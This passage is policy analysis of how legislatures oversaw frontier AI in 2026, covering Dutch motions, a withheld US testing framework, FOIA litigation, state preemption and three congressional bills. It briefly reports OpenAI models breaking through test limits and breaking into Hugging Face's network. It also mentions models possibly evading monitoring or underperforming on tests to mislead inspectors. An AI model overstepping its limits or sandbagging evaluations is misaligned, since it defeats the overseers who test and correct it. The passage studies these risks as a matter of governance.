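The cabinet's answer on superintelligence was firmer. Chris Stoffer, who leads a small conservative Christian party, sent written questions on 10 September after reports that researchers at Anthropic feared AI could wipe out humanity. The state secretary responsible for the digital economy replied on 26 October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (Aerdts, 2026). The same day, *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (Cedar News, 2026) reported that the cabinet saw no merit in a ban on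 superintelligent AI. However, the cabinet acknowledged the concerns and did not rule out that rapid progress could eventually create risks that would disrupt society.

The British government gave a similar answer when more than 70 members of both houses asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, replying that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. When a Conservative peer asked about talks with other governments on regulating superintelligence, the minister described cooperation on testing and research but mentioned no negotiations on binding rules (Goldsmith and Wood (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

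These refusals had few consequences for the two governments, because a letter or a written question requires an answer but doesn't show that a majority of the chamber wants the policy. In November 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the text included a call for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. But most of the resolution concerned other subjects, such as transparency and the use of European AI tools, so the vote is a poor measure of support for a treaty.

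A majority against the government is easier to assemble in the Netherlands than in Britain, because the Dutch coalition that took office in February 2026 had only 66 of the 150 seats in the House. But as in Denmark in the 1980s, the opposition would have to care enough about the issue to challenge the government over it. Dassen also tried to get the government to push for a European summit on AI, which the cabinet considered unnecessary. On 30 June, Dassen (2026, *Motie van het lid Dassen*) asked for an emergency meeting that summer to discuss the consequences and take action. Two days later, Dassen (2026, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen*) asked the government only to urge the president of the European Council to hold an extra summit, with no date. The later wording would be easier for ministers to satisfy, since a single conversation might be enough.

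Members are also asking the government for more AI development. In June, two days before Dassen published his proposals, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026) called on the Netherlands to take the lead in creating the conditions for European frontier AI, including computing power and talent. Felix Klos belongs to D66, the prime minister's party. Wanting a European industry is consistent with wanting a treaty to limit it, but a government can pursue the industry and leave the treaty for later. The cabinet's long-term plan for AI, published on 6 November, emphasized AI's benefits, national security and less dependence on foreign powers (Gore-Langton (2026), *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*). The plan resembles the Klos motion more than Dassen's treaty, though ministers had their own reasons for these priorities.

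Requests for information are more likely to succeed than requests for a ban, because ministers can grant them without changing policy. For example, *Motie van de leden Kathmann en El Boujdaini* (April 2026) asked the government to explore "whether and how" it could include AI in its program when it chairs the Council of Europe in 2027. The government could satisfy that request with a letter explaining the options, even if it never added AI to the program.

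In May 2024, Six Dijkstra (2024), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, pointed to the risk that people could lose control of advanced autonomous systems, and asked the government to map the effects of AI developments. That December, the two Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator published a joint analysis of AI threats. Given the timing, the motion may have prompted the analysis, although the agencies might have written it anyway. They judged that AI able to gain control over people was not a threat to national security for the time being, and that the chance of it becoming one was very small. They expected most of the danger to come from people who used AI maliciously.

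The analysis gave members a written judgment to hold the government to. During OpenAI's internal security tests in 2026, the company's models broke through the limits set for them and compromised other organizations' systems. In September of that year, Nicolaï (2026), a senator from the Party for the Animals, asked in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* whether the government still stood by that judgment.

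## Hearings, secrecy and expert knowledge

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days until the department lifted the last restrictions. The department had cited a security concern without saying what it was. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter that it was apparently a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

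A member of Congress who thought the order too harsh or too mild would have needed to know what the tests had found, how reliable they were and which law the department was relying on. The member would also have needed advice from someone who could tell a minor flaw from a serious one and worked for neither Anthropic nor the administration.

### How legislators find out

A hearing puts answers on the public record, but a witness can claim not to know or remember, as Nvidia's chief executive often did in December. The committee's chair also decides whom to invite, so the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had to ask its Republican chairman for a session with the treasury and commerce secretaries (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing*, 2026).

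Subpoenas usually need the majority's support too, and an administration can resist them for a long time. A House committee subpoenaed Donald Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019. He did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

When the law requires reports, the executive has to provide them every time, no matter who runs the committee. But Congress has to know in advance what to ask for, and reports often arrive late. The 2018 export control law also lets the senior minority-party member of the responsible committee request licensing information from the Commerce Department, as the chair can.

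Much of what members of Congress learn about AI comes from private meetings. Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed session with computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two other people worried about AI (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). People speak more freely in private, but outside experts can't check what they say. In a classified briefing, members also can't repeat what they hear.

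Whistleblowers can reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have got past the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. No law required OpenAI to report such a weakness to Congress. But Saunders could describe only what he had seen before he left, and few employees will risk their careers to testify.

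### Police patrols and fire alarms

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided oversight into two kinds in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress, on its own initiative, checks a sample of an agency's activities for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups find problems and complain to the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

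McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly preferred responding to complaints ("alarms") to routinely checking on agencies ("patrols"). They were answering scholars who had often accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling. Patrols take up time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and voters give members little credit for them. When a constituent complains, the member knows that somebody cares and can take credit for fixing the problem.

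AI oversight in 2026 has mostly responded to incidents and warnings. After OpenAI's models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions for a planned subcommittee investigation. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. LaCasse reports that the resignation and warning were a large part of why three senators started negotiating a safety bill.

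Fire-alarm oversight works only if someone notices the danger and is free to report it. The Hugging Face incident had an outside victim, but if the models had evaded only OpenAI's own monitoring, the public might never have heard about it. The public also cannot easily complain about a secret decision to approve a dangerous model. Similarly, Amy Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* (2011) argues that intelligence agencies have few of the outside interest groups that set off alarms elsewhere. For the gravest risks, the first alarm might also come too late.

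Patrols would catch some of this. An inspector could regularly test models, including those a company uses only internally, and read a sample of the executive's decisions about them. But companies change their models often, so an inspection can be out of date within weeks. Inspectors also tend to look for dangers they already know about, and a model that underperforms on tests could mislead them. A legislature therefore needs both kinds of oversight for frontier AI, and the patrols need technical staff that most legislatures don't have.

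### Congress's lost experts

Congress once had its own expert staff, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972, partly because members were voting on projects like a supersonic airliner with little technical advice except the executive's. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the OTA. The office produced about 750 studies, many of which took more than a year, and usually gave members a set of options instead of a recommendation.

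The work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on missile defense shows why the office was valuable to Congress. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, wrote a paper for the OTA on Ronald Reagan's plan for space-based defenses. Carter had access to classified research and concluded that the chance of a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote to guide national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the OTA withdraw the paper, but the office refused after having outside experts review it again.

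Every year, Congress gave the missile program less money than Reagan requested. It had other reasons, including the cost, so the paper's effect is hard to isolate. But members who doubted the Pentagon could cite an expert who had seen the secret evidence and didn't depend on the Pentagon for a job. Sam Nunn's review of the ABM Treaty record later gave the Senate a similar source.

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which saved about $22 million a year. The majority wanted to show that Congress would cut its own budget first, and critics said the office's studies were slow, duplicated other work or leaned left. The complaint about speed had some merit, since a study that takes 18 months can miss the vote it was meant for. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

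The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done some of the same work since it set up a science and technology team in 2019. The office has a legal right to see most agency records, but no general right to examine a private company's models.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, has lasted longer because it does less. It serves members of both chambers and is best known for its four-page briefings, which outside experts review before publication. It published an introduction to AI in 2023. Its briefings help members ask better questions, but the office doesn't test models or investigate secret programs. A British committee that doubted a minister's account of a dangerous model would have to find its own experts, who would probably not have seen the evidence.

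The gap may widen as governments use AI in their own work. The University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* argues that parliaments should adopt the same tools and train their members and staff to use them. These tools would help a small staff get through many documents, but only if the executive hands them over.

### The framework of August 2026

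In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order directing officials to write a voluntary framework under which AI developers would give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release. The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not publish it.

The order classified the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold that determines which models the framework covers. It did not classify the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Explaining the decision not to publish, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." That is hardly a reason to withhold the framework from the public, and it did not address whether Congress should see the text.

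Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had yet to see the details.

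Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes a framework that covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Several officials share the review, although the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A committee that wanted to know why the government had cleared a model might not know whom to question.

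In September, 28 groups from the left and right asked for the framework's text. They argued that the framework was the only federal check on models before release and that Congress needed the text while debating its own rules (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". The treatment of Anthropic in June supports that view, since companies that saw the government effectively take a rival's product off the market may not feel free to decline a review.

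### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's complaint that the executive was choosing, without oversight from Congress, which companies could release models and which customers could use them.

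The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it told the group that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's list:

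- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, the only record the government cited on its legal authority;
- 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

The government withheld the framework under an exemption for classified national security information. This seems to conflict with the White House official's remark in August. Someone may have classified all or part of the text, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. The government withheld the draft order as privileged internal advice, and the messages partly because they drew on companies' confidential customer lists. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

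The messages also indicate that the government was approving customers before it had a finished framework. The first message is dated 25 June, a day before Anthropic reopened Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners, though the list doesn't name the model.

### Whether Congress received it

No public evidence shows that any congressional committee received the framework. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, signed the letter of 4 August, which asked the administration who evaluated models, by what standards and under what legal authority. The industry meeting took place the same day, so the letter shows only that companies heard the details before he did. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were asking in October how far the industry had influenced the text. A week later, *The Many Open Questions*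 (Conner, 2026) still listed who had access to the framework as an unanswered question.

None of this rules out a confidential briefing for a few senior members. If there was one, it didn't help the rest of Congress, which was by then debating several AI bills.

The lawsuit won't settle the matter for Congress. Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies can't use the law's exemptions to withhold records from Congress. But the Justice Department applies this rule only to committees, usually acting through their chairs, and treats other members much like the public. Republicans chaired the committees in 2026, and the senators who wrote the letters were Democrats. In September, House Democrats were preparing to create an AI committee with subpoena power if they won the chamber.

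### Who holds the test results

Even with the framework, a committee would not know how any particular model had performed, because the developers hold most of that information. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required the largest developers to report safety test results to the Commerce Department, but not to Congress, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The government's main testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A CNN report carried by KEYT said it had roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million in annual funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington,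 but that no agency or company has to act on its findings.

In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the center, by then apparently renamed, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement gives Congress less reason to treat the center's conclusions as independent of the administration, whose decisions Congress wants to check.

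British legislators also depend on the government for unpublished test results. The AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, publishes only some of its results and tests models largely by agreement with the companies. In May 2024, a House of Commons committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not given the institute access to models before release. The committee had no test results of its own, so it asked the government to list the models tested, summarize the findings and name any company that had refused access.

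Publishing more reports would help only partly. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines an OpenAI proposal for developers to publish reports on severe risks, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Khan objects that the company would write the report and choose what to leave out, while the yearly audit would check only whether it had followed its own rules. She suggests that companies also file a full version confidentially with a regulator, and that someone else settle disputes over redactions. Legislators would still depend on the regulator unless the law also gave their committees access to the full version.

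### The case for secrecy

Some of this information is dangerous. People could learn how to break into a network from a detailed report on how a model did it, and test questions about biological weapons could reveal the most useful steps. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could build models that fell just below it, much as Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below the export limits. Companies might share less with the government if they expected their customer lists or unfixed weaknesses to leak.

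These are good reasons to keep many test results from the public, but much weaker ones to keep them from Congress, whose intelligence committees have handled secrets since the 1970s. The law requires agencies to keep those committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the committees have staff with security clearances. The five senators had allowed for secrecy by asking for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if needed. Answering most of their questions, such as how a company could appeal, did not require revealing technical secrets.

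The record of the intelligence committees is also a warning. For years after 2002, the CIA told only a few of their members about its harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects. The Senate committee's staff later read more than six million pages of records and concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The CIA disputed parts of the staff's report. In 2014, the agency's director apologized after its inspector general found that employees had improperly searched computer files the committee's staff were using.

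Access is also of little use if members don't read what they get. Before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, senators could read a 92-page classified assessment of Iraq's weapons, which included dissents from some agencies. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary. Test reports on a frontier model would be harder to read, so a committee would need cleared staff who understood them and could examine the underlying results.

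## Frontier AI legislation in the United States

A statute could turn the administration's private testing arrangements into public duties and give congressional committees a right to see the results. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. For much of the previous eighteen months, members had argued about whether to stop the states from regulating AI, and Congress twice refused President Donald Trump's wish that it do so.

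### Two refusals

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption mattered for AI because several states were legislating ahead of Congress. After California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024, state legislators focused less on making developers liable for harm and more on making them explain their precautions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan that would all require major developers to publish how they assess and limit risks.

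In May 2025, the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by one vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the bill in the Senate with a simple majority, but the procedure excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the clause so that states would have to comply with the ban to receive federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

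Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, the clause's main supporter, and then abandoned it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause. That margin is a poor measure of how many senators wanted AI regulation, because even Cruz voted for removal once he saw he had lost.

Trump asked for preemption again in November 2025, preferably in the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out. Members of Congress can use a must-pass bill to impose a provision on a president who needs the bill. The tactic is less useful to a president, because members who oppose his provision can pass the bill without it.

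### What Trump did without Congress

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose leftover broadband money, as far as existing law allowed. The order revived part of the provision the Senate had voted to remove five months earlier.

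An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. The administration has to convince a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or find an agency that Congress has empowered to override it. California enacted a frontier AI law in September 2025. New York's governor signed one that December, after the president's executive order on state AI laws, and Illinois followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

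Congress clearly influenced preemption. It rejected what the White House had said it wanted, and Trump fell back on slower and weaker measures. Had the ten-year ban become law, those three states might not have been able to enforce their rules, which in December 2026 were still the country's main binding law on frontier AI.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a national policy framework for AI. In it, the White House insisted that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own fields, and industry would lead on standards.

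Even members of Congress who wanted a national law soon went further than the White House. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden certain state laws for three years, which was part of what the White House wanted. But it would also have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal 2029, FedScoop reported.

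The draft pleased few people. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some companies opposed it too, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted it would get out of committee. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption so sweeping that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

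Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in July, when they introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to FAI, a think tank, the act would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI. By December, Trahan's revised version would no longer override stronger state laws. Within a year, preemption, Trump's main legislative request on AI, had disappeared from the leading frontier safety bills.

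### The administration turns to testing

The executive branch acted on AI safety before Congress did. CAISI signed testing agreements with three developers in May 2026, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which led to the voluntary review framework. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed how much power the government had over developers under existing law.

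In September, the administration also reached an accord with leading AI companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an "era of super intelligence" and an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), Trump announced the force on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force.

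The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. No federal statute requires them to do so, so the deadline depends on the companies' cooperation and any other pressure the government can apply. The president can also extend or drop the deadline.

The usual objection to the administration's approach is that it relies on companies to act voluntarily. In September, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, welcomed proposals to put independent monitors inside AI companies, but argued that only legislation could require every company to have them (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). In a letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published on 16 September, a coalition called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them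 to."

### Did Congress cause the turn?

This claim is easier to judge than most like it, because the March framework shows what the White House intended shortly before it changed course. The White House wanted industry-led standards and no new regulator in March, but by June it was asking to examine models before release.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Bullock calls the model's hacking abilities unprecedented and writes that the whole policy debate changed with the announcement. He saw the biggest change among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. Congress passed nothing on frontier safety in the weeks that followed. The Obernolte–Trahan draft came out two days after Trump's order, although officials may already have known what was in the draft.

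The timing and the White House's earlier plans both suggest that Mythos Preview, not Congress, prompted the White House's shift in the spring. Company requests explain the shift less well, because some companies had been making them for a long time. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted developers of powerful models to disclose how they tested them before release. The White House had ignored such requests for months. Public opinion is not a much better explanation, because the White House proposed very few rules in March even though most Americans wanted them.

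Congress may have had more influence in the autumn. In mid-September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The next day, members of both parties called on House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force followed within three weeks. A president who dislikes regulation might well offer an accord and a task force to ease the pressure.

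But the same incidents and whistleblowers that alarmed Congress could have prompted the White House to act on its own. Company leaders also met Trump just before he announced the force, and an election was a month away. Showing that the White House acted because of Congress would require a White House plan from August that lacked the accord or the force, or a candid account from an official who worked on them.

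### Why no law passed before the election

Trump's opposition was the largest obstacle. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described Trump as opposed to regulation, three months after he asked for early access to models. He seems to have objected less to government testing than to rules he couldn't change himself.

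Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, including one that would have required incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. None had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican leaders had little reason to schedule a vote that would divide their own members and embarrass the president, and Trump could have vetoed any bill he disliked.

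Preemption also divided people who might otherwise have agreed. Its supporters in Congress and industry were unlikely to accept federal safety rules unless they replaced state laws, while many safety advocates thought the state laws were too valuable to give up. In its September letter, the coalition asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it. This proposal left out the main thing industry stood to gain from a federal law.

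The most serious warnings also came late, in September, which left members of Congress only a few weeks before the final stretch of the campaign. They had several rival bills to choose from, including a Senate bill that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was reportedly writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that legislators were more willing to regulate but had no quick way to do it.

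By October, Democrats expected to win the election, which gave them a reason to wait. A party that expects to control both chambers in January gives up a lot by compromising in November. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that some Democrats worried Republicans would use the weeks between the election and the new Congress to push through a weaker bill. Waiting also had a drawback, because developers kept releasing stronger models.

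### Three bills

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

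| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | independent organizations | independent organizations | government evaluators working inside companies |
| How the government can stop a model | by blocking it if it is dangerous | by refusing the approval needed for release | by blocking release, with emergency orders available early |
| Binding federal safety standards | no | approval required for each advanced model | yes |
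| Stronger state laws | stay in force | stay in force | stay in force |
| Republican sponsor | none on the revised bill | none | Maloy |

A detailed summary of FRONTIER from July, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), shows how such a system could work. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Duties increase with a company's size:

- **Every frontier developer** publishes a report on a model's abilities and risks when it releases one, and tells the government about critical safety incidents.
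- **Large developers** also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. These companies have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- **Very large developers** also hire a licensed verification organization that can see unredacted records at any time. They have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion.

A company moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on training but sold almost nothing would be in the lowest tier. If it also never released its models, it would have to report little more than serious incidents to the government. This is a significant gap in the coverage of loss-of-control risk, because loss of control could begin inside a company that has no customers.

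The July text defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident had to involve certain kinds of weapons, serious crimes that the model committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. If a verification organization found such a risk to be imminent, it had 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of the order.

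That procedure would have constrained the executive as well as the companies, because the July bill made it the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration would have found it harder to repeat its June treatment of Anthropic, though officials could still have tried to avoid the procedure by citing another kind of risk.

### Who should do the testing

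Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, independent verification organizations would test the models. These verifiers could pay specialists more than the government does and grow faster than an agency. But in July's version of FRONTIER, the developer chose its verifier, and a verifier that depends on a few very large clients has a reason not to upset them. The bill's safeguards were federal licenses for verifiers and yearly reports from Congress's auditor on whether they were independent of the industry.

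The SAFE AI Act would avoid that conflict of interest by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally and before release. MONITOR's approval requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, applies to release.

The government would have difficulty finding enough evaluators. Congress would have to expand CAISI greatly, which would require an appropriation as well as the law itself. Government evaluators also answer to the president, whose administration has already paused CAISI's public reports.

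A related weakness of all three bills is that they depend on the Commerce Department being willing to use its power to stop a model. Under the July text, a verifier had to report an imminent catastrophe to the secretary, but the secretary only had to consider an order. An administration that didn't want to slow American companies could choose not to act. The July text also let state attorneys general who opted in seek fines of up to $1 million a day for some violations, so enforcement would not have depended entirely on the federal government. But the fines could not stop a dangerous model that complied with the rules.

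### Speed limits and start dates

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a frontier model. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. The bill would also make a developer liable when its model harms others through actions the developer didn't intend.

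Maloy's support makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should show that they have "done their homework" and that the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. That room for state safeguards gives a Republican who values her state's right to regulate a reason to support this bill that she wouldn't have had for the June draft.

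The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. FRONTIER's July text set a shorter deadline of 180 days for writing its main rules. Officials need time to hire evaluators, consult the public and write standards that will survive in court. But the turn from the March framework to the June order took less than three months, and 18 months is long enough for several generations of models.

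### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for the technology. Sanders has since called AI a national emergency and told CNN that members of Congress were "beginning to wake up", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

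The bill's most disputed provision would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Supporters of a ban need such a provision because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late. But a broader list of traits would cover more existing products, and the libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. A ban in one country also wouldn't stop developers elsewhere, so it would work much better with an international agreement, which the administration has shown no sign of wanting.

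Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI impose similar restrictions, but Casar would write the prohibition into law instead of leaving the decision to an agency.

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a less drastic bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for most technology bills, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The idea has a political advantage because few people want to argue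 against being able to turn a system off, but it does less about models whose files other people have already copied.

### The case against new laws

The White House's main argument is that different rules in 50 states would burden American companies, especially small ones, while China catches up. Cruz calls the result a chaotic patchwork. Obernolte and Trahan made a milder case in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), presenting a single national law as a way to protect Americans as well as support innovation.

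The argument is stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety. States have considered hundreds of AI bills on subjects from hiring to deepfakes, and a small company could struggle to follow them all. But only three states had enacted frontier laws by October, and those laws are similar and apply mainly to very wealthy developers. Each of the three December bills would add federal duties to the state ones, so none would simplify compliance for these developers.

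Trump's advisers have also questioned why companies ask for regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. Licensing can have that effect, because rich companies can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers. FRONTIER's tiers reduce this danger by placing the heaviest duties on the largest companies. The spending thresholds also protect small laboratories, although they create a gap for secretive ones.

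Critics on the left share the suspicion. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were burning through their investors' money, and asked why Democrats didn't just use existing laws. Existing laws can punish a company that deceives its customers or causes harm, but they are much less useful for examining a model before it hurts anyone, which is the main purpose of all three bills.

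### What Democratic control changes

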